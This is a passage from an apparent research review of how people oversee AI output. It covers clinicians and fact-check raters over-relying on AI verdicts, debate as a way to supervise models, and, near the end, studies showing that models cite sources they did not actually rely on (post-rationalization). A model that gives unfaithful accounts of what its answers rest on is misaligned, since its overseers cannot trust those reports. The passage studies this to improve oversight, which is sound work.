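The newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors who got erroneous suggestions on three of six cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for doctors who got suggestions without errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the first group scored about 23 percentage points lower than the second on the other three.

However, a doctor can reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without over-relying on it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors talk to 260 simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and generated possible diagnoses with brief rationales, but the doctors could see its output in only some of them. One of the researchers works for the company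 that makes the assistant.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 39% if it was hidden. The doctor and the assistant had heard the same conversation, and it had misled them both. Only the 17-point difference could be due to the doctor following the assistant, and it might be chance (p = 0.09). Studies that only count how often clinicians agree with wrong advice, as Spitzer and colleagues do, will include some of these shared mistakes.

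There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a physician. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

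### Who should go first?

A hospital could ask clinicians to make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, so that they at least consider the evidence independently. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to commit to a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing first seems to work like general distrust of the AI, leading people to reject more of its good advice as well as its bad advice.

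In Pesapane's experiment, the order made almost no difference. Radiologists gave in to wrong ratings about a third of the time either way.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues adapted GPT-4 to analyse a case separately from the clinician and then produce a table of where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. Clinicians could then discuss the case with the AI. This is a more specific disclosure than a heatmap because it shows what the clinician and the AI each left out.

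The trial had 70 physicians, nearly all of them specialists in internal medicine. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 first answered using ordinary reference sources and then consulted the AI. Answers based on ordinary sources scored 75% on average. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was clearer on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, where those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI alone scored 87%.

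An earlier trial used the same cases with an ordinary version of GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the AI alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the collaborative design. That is plausible, but everyone in their trial had to submit each case to the AI and read its answer, whereas physicians in the earlier trial only had access to it. Physicians in the new trial may have done better simply because they saw more of a good model's answers. Both groups in the new trial also got the comparison table, so the trial can't show what the table itself contributed.

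The most interesting finding on double-counting concerns the AI's diagnoses. When physicians went first, they pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI was supposed to ignore those answers in its own analysis. But in a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, and in only 3% when the AI went first.

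The AI had apparently anchored on the physician's answers, so what the table showed as agreement would partly have been the physician's own opinion repeated. Nearly all participants said that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses. For the agreement to be independent, the software would have to withhold the physician's answers from the model until the model has finished its own analysis.

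The trial didn't include planted errors, so it doesn't show whether pointing out disagreements helps physicians resist the AI when it is wrong. When physicians assessed a case themselves before consulting the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the consultation.

### What clinicians say they want to know

In interviews, clinicians usually ask for more information about a model's reasons. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 nurses, physicians and other clinicians who worked with CONCERN, a system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. CONCERN shows a green, yellow or red circle for each patient, and clinicians can click to see how much each of five kinds of data contributed. They wanted to see these factors to decide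 whether to trust the prediction. They also trusted the system more when its prediction matched their own impression.

CONCERN shows why that can be a mistake. It bases its predictions largely on nurses' notes and how often nurses write them and check vital signs, because nurses change what they record when a patient worries them. One nurse told interviewers that if she was worried about a patient and the circle was red, she could use it as evidence that the patient needed treatment. But the circle may be red because she was worried, so a physician who hears about both could count the same concern twice. The list of contributing factors would show this overlap to anyone who knows how to read it.

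People can also become more confident without re-examining anything. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed an assessment after seeing an AI's output. When they had changed their confidence but not their rating, the most common reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

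The clinicians whom Blythe and colleagues interviewed wanted to query the model and see missing context, such as how a patient's readings had changed over time, rather than be given reasons. They also worried about tunnel vision. Blythe and colleagues recommend that software not suggest diagnoses before someone has physically examined the patient.

That seems to contradict Everett and colleagues' result, in which physicians did at least as well when the AI went first. But their physicians worked from written cases, with the facts already collected. At the bedside, an early suggestion can also influence which facts a clinician collects, so she may never look for the ones the model lacked.

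Some clinicians care less about explanations than about results. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses alerts that were correct, with explanations from two methods that sometimes named different causes. The discrepancies didn't bother them much, provided that the alert was accurate. They expected explanations to matter most in complex cases and while they were getting used to a tool. In practice, though, a clinician doesn't know whether a new alert is accurate, and the explanation is supposed to help her find out. (Whether such explanations correctly report what influenced the model is a separate problem.)

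In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about an AI that sounds confident when it is wrong. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes can usually be detected, for instance from "the uncertainty in their voice".

None of these interviews measured whether the information people asked for would improve their decisions, and people's opinions may be a poor guide to what helps them. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rated all three forms of output as about equally helpful, although one form led to much better diagnoses than the other two.

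### Rules that count on disclosure

Lawmakers have assumed that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation can judge it, most clearly in the independent-review condition of the 21st Century Cures Act. The exemption that carries this condition doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the heatmap trials don't test the condition directly. The trials with written advice come closer. In Khanna and colleagues' trial, students could read the reasons for each diagnosis, and the reasons made them more likely to accept the diagnosis even when it was wrong.

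The law's word "independently" also matters, because a physician who reviews only the evidence the software selected can't tell what it left out. The Food and Drug Administration has recommended that such software also flag missing or unexpected input data. This would at least alert the physician to some gaps, but software can only flag missing data that its designers expected it to have.

In January 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services published a separate rule on the software that hospitals use for patient records. It requires developers of certified software to give users access to "source attributes" for the predictive models they supply. These include a model's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, its test results, and whether its inputs include characteristics such as age, sex or race. In December 2025, the department proposed repealing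 these requirements as part of a broader effort to reduce regulation.

Source attributes describe a model in general, and clinicians would read them at most once. The closest test is the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists were told what information the AI used and still appeared to double-count it. A true statement about a model's inputs can also mislead. For example, an X-ray model that isn't given a patient's age can still be biased by age, because it can infer age from the bones.

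This doesn't make a strong case for repeal, because no trial has tested source attributes, and they may be more useful to the people who choose a hospital's software than to clinicians at the bedside. A hospital that knows a model has never been tested on patients like its own can decide not to buy it, so its clinicians won't have to catch the model's mistakes.

The European Union's AI Act makes similar demands of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The mammogram experiments suggest that interpreting an output is easier than noticing when it is wrong. Dratsch's radiologists knew exactly what a BI-RADS rating meant, but most of them still made errors when the model's rating was incorrect.

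Article 14, on human oversight, takes more account of human weaknesses. It requires providers to design each system so that overseers can understand its limits, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The doctors in Pakistan had training and were free to reject ChatGPT's suggestions, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. A provider could give overseers everything Article 14 lists without measuring how many errors they catch.

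## Should raters of AI answers see the model's sources, its reasoning or its verdict?

In most of the clinical trials, a model's reasons came with its diagnosis, so nobody could tell which had swayed the clinicians. Jain and colleagues separated the two by showing different groups of raters different parts of the output from their fact-checker at Google DeepMind. The fact-checker produces search results, quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score.

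The raters checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might concern which elements fertilise algae, in an answer about why some lakes are green. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each sentence, and Jain and colleagues treated their majority view as the truth. The raters came from Prolific and had not been selected for skill at fact-checking.

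The paper first appeared in October 2025, but its fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. The fact-checker's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. The findings about how raters respond to different kinds of help may stay relevant for longer.

### Leaving the easy sentences to the AI

The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right about 75.1%, and taking the most common of the five or six ratings for each sentence raised this to 80.6%, so a company that had to choose between the AI and the raters would choose the AI.

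But the AI was much less accurate when its confidence score was low. On the 280 sentences where the score was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues gave those 280 sentences to people and let the AI decide the other 1,638, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The AI alone would misjudge about 236 sentences, and the AI and the raters together about 205. This method can't correct roughly 125 of the AI's errors, because the AI was confident about them and no person sees them. Even perfect raters could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. The tram error could easily be one of the 125, since the AI's confidence is high whenever every run finds the same mistaken article.

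Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller.

### Ten versions of the same screen

Next, they tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences it was least sure about. It isn't obvious that it could, since on those sentences it was less accurate than the people it was supposed to help. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. All of them could search the web, and the groups differed in what they saw from the AI:

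- One group saw nothing.
- One saw only the search results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- Six saw different combinations of the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score. The smallest was the bare verdict and the largest was the full output. Reasoning always came with the quotations it cited.
- One saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a debate.

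The search results and quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. The table compares the group that saw them with the group that got no help and a group that also saw the reasoning and verdict.

| What raters saw from the AI | Accuracy on all 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
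| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. One chart caption in the paper puts the unaided raters at 69.3%, but the detailed results give 67.3%, which fits their scores in the last two columns.)

Quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right, but made them do much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This gain and loss nearly cancelled out. Also showing the confidence score barely changed this pattern.

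When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with either its reasoning or a confidence score did significantly worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw only a verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, did somewhat worse, but those differences could be chance.

The benefit of quotations is less certain than the harm from verdicts with reasoning. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group, and the p-value for quotations was 0.023. Even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be nearly a one in five chance of at least one p-value that low. In a further test that offered raters a bonus for accuracy, those with quotations scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raters offered the bonus still followed wrong verdicts that came with reasoning.

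The best kind of help also depends on how often the AI is right. If raters always behaved as they did in the table, showing them the reasoning and verdict would make them more accurate than showing quotations alone once the AI was right about more than 74% of the sentences. Quotations did better here partly because the routing had selected sentences the AI was weak on. Someone who tested the same screens on every sentence might choose the version that does the most harm on the sentences people actually receive.

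### One round of debate

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A person who can't answer a hard question may still be able to tell which of two opposing arguments is better. In this experiment, each side made its case once and could not reply to the other.

The debate group scored 64.9%, the lowest of the ten, though not significantly below the unaided raters. Seeing both sides seems to have protected raters from over-reliance, since they did no worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong, but they also did no better where it was right. They may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as the next longest version. The fact-checker also had not been trained to argue both sides.

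Jain and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Here the judges could search the same web as the AI, so the debaters may have had little new to tell them.

### Did the raters find anything the AI had missed?

The study measures how often raters were right, but when the AI is right, a rater can be right just by accepting the AI's quotation.

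Raters' accuracy rose by 8 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 2.5 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. If the list of sources had prompted raters to look for what it left out, they should have improved most where the AI was wrong. The quotations seem mainly to have given raters evidence from the AI that they would not otherwise have found. That is useful, and raters could still disagree with the AI, but it does not show that they supplied evidence the AI lacked.

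Even a rater who corrects the AI may not have added any new information. The AI sometimes finds the right page but misreads it, and a rater who reads the quotation carefully can then reach the right answer from the AI's own evidence. To distinguish these corrections from ones based on new information, Jain and colleagues would have had to record what the raters found for themselves.

Raters who start from the AI's sources may also come to share its errors, and the table of results allows a rough check. If raters' errors were unrelated to the AI's, raters would be equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. Unaided raters were about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, presumably because some sentences are hard for everyone. The gap was 15 points for raters who saw quotations, and about 41 for those who also saw the reasoning and verdict. The increase from 10 to 15 may be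 chance, but the increase to 41 shows that raters' mistakes can closely follow the AI's.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found clearer signs of shared errors. The researchers retrieved ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each of 200 claims, and both an AI and some of the participants used them. For 18.5% of the claims, the paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed to judge them. The AI was right about 67.6% of those claims and 80.4% of the others. People who relied on the paragraphs, or on the AI's account of them, were also less accurate when evidence was missing, but people who saw only the claims were not. This suggests that the same missing evidence misled both the AI and the people checking it, and that the claims weren't simply harder.

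If several people rate each sentence, showing them all the same list of sources can also make their ratings more alike, which would weaken a majority vote. This did not happen to a great extent in the DeepMind study. In a follow-up with 264 raters who all saw the AI's search results and quotations, individual raters were correct on 75.1% of the 280 sentences and the majority was correct on 84.5%, so the raters must still have been making many different mistakes.

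### What changed with practice

Combining the AI with the majority ratings from that follow-up gave 91.3% accuracy, the study's best result. The AI alone reached 87.7%, and the AI with unaided raters reached 89.3%.

Much of the final two-point gain may come from practice rather than the quotations. The follow-up was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, while the 89.3% came from the first round. When Jain and colleagues tested raters from the same pool again in a later round, unaided individuals were right about 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. The follow-up raters, who had the quotations, scored only one point higher.

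The quotations did not significantly help these more practised raters. When the AI and the raters divided the sentences as before, their combined accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. Showing raters the full output, including the verdict and confidence score, now lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and the combined accuracy to 88.9%.

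One possible reason is that practised raters had learned to find the same pages as the AI. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the overlap would then have grown and the quotations would have added less, while the penalty for misusing a verdict remained. The study can't confirm this because it didn't record which pages raters found. Another possible reason is that the better raters were more likely to keep taking part.

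A company can't test a display on new raters and assume it will still help them months later. The kind of help that worked best for beginners became useless, and showing everything, which at first made no overall difference, later made raters worse.

### Why did explanations mislead people in one experiment and not in another?

Si and colleagues' main experiment used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged whether 20 claims, written by other crowdworkers to fool people, were true or false. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, some saw an explanation in which the model gave its verdict, and some saw both. Another group saw one argument that the claim was true and one that it was false.

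| What participants saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who had explanations took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for people who had the paragraphs, and overall accuracy was about the same (74% and 73%). But when the AI was wrong, people with explanations did worse than chance.

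Showing the paragraphs as well didn't help significantly, even though people could then check the explanation against them. People who saw both took slightly longer than people who saw only the paragraphs, and were less accurate when the AI was wrong (43% against 54%). The difference in accuracy isn't reliable with 16 people per group, but it gives no reason to think the explanation added anything.

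As in the DeepMind debate, showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but also made them less accurate when the AI was right. The AI could often write a convincing case for a false claim by inventing a detail. Sometimes it failed to argue for its assigned side, so both arguments reached the same conclusion, and participants took this as a sign that the conclusion was right.

More than two years later, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about explanations. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims using Qwen2.5-14B, a small model that anyone can download. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its level of certainty, and could open two documents it had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

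Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. They rated the explanations as helpful, but the explanations made no significant difference to how often they accepted the AI's correct verdicts (73%) or its wrong ones (36%). Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to over-reliance when people can see the evidence.

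The apparent contradiction with Si and colleagues may arise because the two experiments made different comparisons. When Si and colleagues added an explanation to the paragraphs, they also added the AI's verdict. Warren and colleagues gave every group the verdict and a certainty score, a combination that significantly increased over-reliance in the DeepMind study. If it also increased over-reliance here, it would have done so in all three groups, and comparing them could not reveal it.

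The participants also answered different questions. Si and colleagues asked whether each claim was true. Warren and colleagues asked whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, so anyone with doubts could choose more research without penalty. Having that option makes it easier to resist a wrong verdict, but choosing it doesn't show that the person could have found the right one.

Warren and colleagues originally planned to ask whether each claim was true or false. In trial sessions with only three people, they noticed that participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. They changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would engage with the AI. This matters for the design of rating tasks because raters who have to approve or reject the AI's answer start from that answer, but might read the evidence for themselves if they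 had to judge the claim instead.

Checking was also easier in the later experiment because participants had two documents to read instead of ten long paragraphs, and the explanations quoted the passages they relied on. Some participants used the explanations to catch mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". The researchers had also edited the explanations for consistency. They had chosen the claims so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, which gave attentive participants more reason to be suspicious than they would have with most systems.

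Even under these conditions, participants read less when they had an explanation. Only 55% to 57% of them opened all the documents, compared with 83% of participants without one. Reading less did no visible harm when the documents were short and the explanations quoted them fairly, but it could do more harm when an explanation leaves out the passage that matters.

The later experiment supports putting evidence where people can easily read it, but it doesn't show that adding a verdict and an explanation helps. Participants liked the combination, but every group saw a verdict, and the experiment didn't measure whether participants could tell true claims from false ones.

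Warren and colleagues also removed the names of the sources, to keep participants from relying on familiar ones. Participants missed having the names, and some treated statistics as a sign of reliability instead. A list without source names would be a poor guide for the tram rater. She would see a precise figure of 40,000 without learning that it came from one local newspaper, and she couldn't tell whether she had already read the article.

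### Better explanations, and no verdict at all

The early explanations may have misled people because weak models wrote them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the best case by using explanations from people. Their 406 participants, including professional journalists, judged news articles with the help of a truthfulness rating. Some also saw a written explanation based on the work of the fact-checking site Snopes.

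Journalists and crowdworkers both had higher median accuracy with these explanations, but their results also varied more. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that explanations don't consistently improve performance and can make people overconfident. Better writing alone does not seem to make an explanation a reliable aid to checking.

Removing the verdict also has a drawback, at least in some tasks. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared people who saw an AI's recommendation with people who saw only its explanation. Those without the recommendation were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but more than twice as likely to go against it when it was right. A third design, which organised the evidence for and against each possible answer, avoided much of the second problem.

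Withholding the AI's reasoning and verdict did less harm in the DeepMind study. When the AI was right, raters who saw only search results and quotations gave the wrong answer about 21% of the time, compared with 14% for those who also saw the reasoning and verdict. They may have needed the verdict less because a short quotation about a single factual sentence often makes the answer plain. When the evidence is harder to interpret, people who see it without the AI's conclusion may miss help they need.

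### Reviewing suggested labels

Many raters have much less to check. They sort texts into categories, and the AI suggests a category for each text without giving evidence or reasons. In an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, Schroeder and colleagues measured how much such suggestions influence the people reviewing them.

The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal" (a reason for getting vaccinated). A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some groups also saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested.

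People working without suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. People who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions appeared. When the software highlighted the suggested answers in advance, all five people chose the same suggested label 38% of the time, up from 8%.

These raters agreed because they had all seen the same suggestions. Researchers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality because they assume the raters answered separately, so somebody who saw only the final labels might think these raters were unusually reliable.

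The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored the model against the human labels on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and mistaken labels. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen the model's suggestions.

The change affected what a reader would learn from the conversations. Raters gave the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them. A health official using the second set of labels would conclude that far more people had consulted the data before deciding on a vaccine.

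One group of raters was told that the suggested labels came from an AI, while another saw them without being told their origin. Both groups accepted them at similar rates. This was the most basic disclosure possible, since it identified the source of each label but gave raters no reasons for it and nothing to check.

This doesn't prove that the raters' new labels were worse. The task has no single right answer, the crowdworkers agreed only moderately to begin with, and some of them may have learned from the suggestions. They did report understanding the task better. But even if the labels improved, they could no longer serve as an independent test of the model. Raters also spent longer on each excerpt with the suggestions (66 to 79 seconds) than without them (54 seconds), although part of the difference came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

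A second model would not be a fully independent check either. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's but only 0.44 against the unaided human labels. The two models seem to interpret the categories similarly to each other and differently from people.

A simple way to preserve people's independence is to show them the model's suggestions only after they have answered. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, annotators gave their own answer before they saw the model's. An expert then reviewed the cases where the answers differed. Sometimes the model had caught something people missed, such as an Italian complaint that a dish did not look vegetarian. The project could benefit from the model and still keep a record of what people thought on their own.

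Having annotators answer first is like asking clinicians to diagnose first, which made veterinary radiologists reject good advice as well as bad. That matters less for labelling, because the annotator's first answer is still useful data even if they refuse to change it, and a third person can settle the disagreement.

### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

Labels refer to a text that the rater can read in a minute, whereas reviewers of grant or business proposals have to judge a longer document and predict something uncertain. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested written reasons from an AI on such work. They had 228 people screen 48 proposals submitted to a health competition run by MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises.

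Screeners made 3,002 decisions, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail verdict from GPT-4 on each of five criteria, or with the verdicts and a written rationale for each. Everyone could read the application. GPT-4 passed only 42% of the applications, largely because the researchers had set a high threshold. Screeners passed 68% without AI, 62% with verdicts alone, and 57% with verdicts and rationales.

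Rationales mattered for only two of the five criteria. Those two depended on opinion, such as whether the proposal deserved an outside reviewer's time. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on one of them, screeners rejected it 24% of the time unaided, 44% with a bare verdict and about 56% with a rationale as well. The other three criteria were fairly objective, such as whether the team had built a prototype. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on one of these, a verdict with a rationale influenced screeners about as much as a bare verdict.

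A likely reason is that people can check a claim about a prototype. If the rationale is that the team has none, the screener can find a photograph of one in the application. The screener has nothing to look up when the rationale is that the idea lacks depth, and a fluent paragraph may be more developed than their own impression after two minutes of reading. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal, experts deferred to it about as much as students did.

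Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. Among screeners who saw a rationale for an objective failure, those who clicked more were more likely to overrule the AI. This fits the idea that rationales are safer when people have something to check, but screeners who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to find support for their view.

Agreeing with more of GPT-4's rejections could have improved the screeners' choices, since they may have been too generous without help. Lane and colleagues compared the choices with ratings by outside judges, and found that screeners who saw only verdicts selected better proposals than those who also saw rationales. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, is more cautious. It reports that both kinds of AI help led to better choices than no help, and that rationales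 made screeners follow the AI more often without further improving their choices. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues also warn that rationales may lead screeners to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

The most recent account, Wright's trade publication article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), is even less favourable, reporting that recommendations may lead to worse decisions when they come with explanations. The accounts differ on whether explanations made decisions worse, but none found an improvement.

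In Lane and colleagues' study, no group saw evidence without a verdict, the format that worked best for DeepMind's new raters. GPT-4 could have marked the passages in each application that bear on a criterion and left the decision to the screener. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends comparing at least four arrangements, none of which is evidence alone: people alone, a prediction without reasons, a prediction with reasons linked to evidence, and a system that passes on only some of the cases.

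MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes the organization's own tool, which uses a form of the last arrangement. The tool estimates each application's chance of passing and sorts the applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". As with DeepMind's 280 sentences, this directs people's attention to the cases where the AI is unsure. But the AI may well confidently fail an unconventional proposal, and if staff read only the applications marked "To Review", nobody will have the chance to disagree with that verdict.

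## Can a model's account of what it relied on be believed?

The experiments with raters and clinicians measured how people respond to the sources and reasons a model gives. They did not establish whether the model had relied on these. A disclosure is unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the output or lists something that didn't.

These two faults lead an overseer into opposite mistakes. In the earlier example, a clinician and an AI each flag a patient for a rare disease, and the second flag matters only if it rests on different evidence. If the AI's account omits a blood test that both used, the clinician will take its flag as independent and may treat a patient who is probably healthy. If the account lists the blood test but the AI relied on something she hasn't seen, she will dismiss its flag as a repetition and may send home a patient who is probably ill.

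The tram overseer with a forecast and four counts loses more accuracy by wrongly discarding evidence than by double-counting it. If the AI's two counts are both hers and the list omits them, double-counting raises her expected squared error from 0.200 to 0.224. If both counts are new but the list wrongly includes them as hers, she ignores them, and her error stays at 0.200 when using them would have lowered it to 1/7, or about 0.143.

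### What the model was given

A list of inputs is the easiest disclosure to check, because engineers can get it from the model's design. But the list doesn't show that the model used everything it received. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a language model that got a wrong result from a calculator and still reported the right answer. The problem was so simple that the model had worked out the answer while reading the problem. If the calculator had been right, the record would not have shown whether the model used its result.

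A language model's training data is also an input, and no list for a single case covers it. If the newspaper article about the tram was in that data, the model might produce the figure of 40,000 without finding the article in its search.

A model doesn't always use what it remembers. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, questions along with passages that contained the answers. For 220 of the claims they examined, about half, the model could also give the answer without the passages. But when they changed the fact in the passages, the model followed the changed version for 191 of those 220.

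### Citations that support an answer and citations that caused it

An overseer can check a quotation word for word, but a match doesn't show that the model got its answer there.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then attach a document that agrees. The paper calls this post-rationalization. The answer and the citation look the same as if the model had taken the answer from the document.

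Researchers tested this with Command R+, a model designed to answer questions from documents and cite them. It answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase from an answer, usually two to four words, for which the model had cited one passage, and added it to the end of another passage that did not support the answer. When they asked again, the added words led the model to cite the altered passage 12% of the time if it was a random one, and 57% of the time if it was a relevant one that the model had not cited before.

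Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. They then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of an old Batman episode that mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

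Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model would have cited each passage without the added words. This matters because some versions of the test use a passage that the model already cites for another statement. The model had cited all of these passages before the change and went on citing them 79% to 90% of the time, so this high rate doesn't show that the added words drew the citations. For relevant passages that it had not cited, the added words moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on questions about other web pages. These rates are well below 57%, but the model and the way of counting cases were also different. Three versions of the model that developers had trained further, with rewards for correct answers, did no better.

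Moving a citation does not reveal where the answer came from. Abbas and colleagues tested the answer's source more directly by replacing a date or number with a false one throughout the passages. A model that still gives the original value must have taken it from memory. For example, the altered passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model cited two of them for its statement that the empire began in 1037.

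Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory in this sense. The rate rose with model size within the Qwen family, and the four larger models attached citations to nearly all such claims. The test partly measures good sense, since a model should resist an absurd date. When the researchers moved dates by only two to five years, the two models they tested had rates of 4.6% and 8.5%. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the rate for today's leading models is unknown.

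Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim was no better than chance at finding the claims that came from the model's memory. This was partly a fault in the software, because the researchers had altered the passages to contradict those claims, and an accurate checker should have caught the contradictions. In ordinary use, the passage would usually agree with a claim made from memory, so even a perfect checker would not flag it.

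Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for what drives its decision to cite a document. They gave it the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which changed that decision. It depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal state as it produced the answer was not among the most decisive signals. In this small model at least, citing seems to happen in parallel with answering rather than result from it.

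Suppose the tram model recalls the figure of 40,000 from the newspaper article but cites a travel blog that gives the same figure. The rater can check the blog and confirm that the citation is accurate. If she has already read the article, she will think the model relied on the blog and that she now has two sources, when the model's answer came from the same article she had read.

### Removing sources to see what changes

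Instead of asking a model for its sources, one can take sources away and see whether the answer survives. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method for this at MIT. It removes random sets of sentences or documents from the material given to the model, and records how probable the original answer is each time. It then fits a simple formula:

log-odds of the answer = constant + sum of the scores of the sources left in

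A source's score is its estimated effect on the answer. The fitting procedure sets most scores to zero, because usually only a few sources matter. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to identify the two main sentences out of 98.

Suppose the tram model receives the newspaper article, a blog post and a timetable, and answers "40,000". The timetable makes no difference, and the other two have these effects:

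| Sources left in | Probability of "40,000" | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the article nor the blog | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| Blog only | 31% | 4 to 9 |
| Article only | 80% | 4 to 1 |
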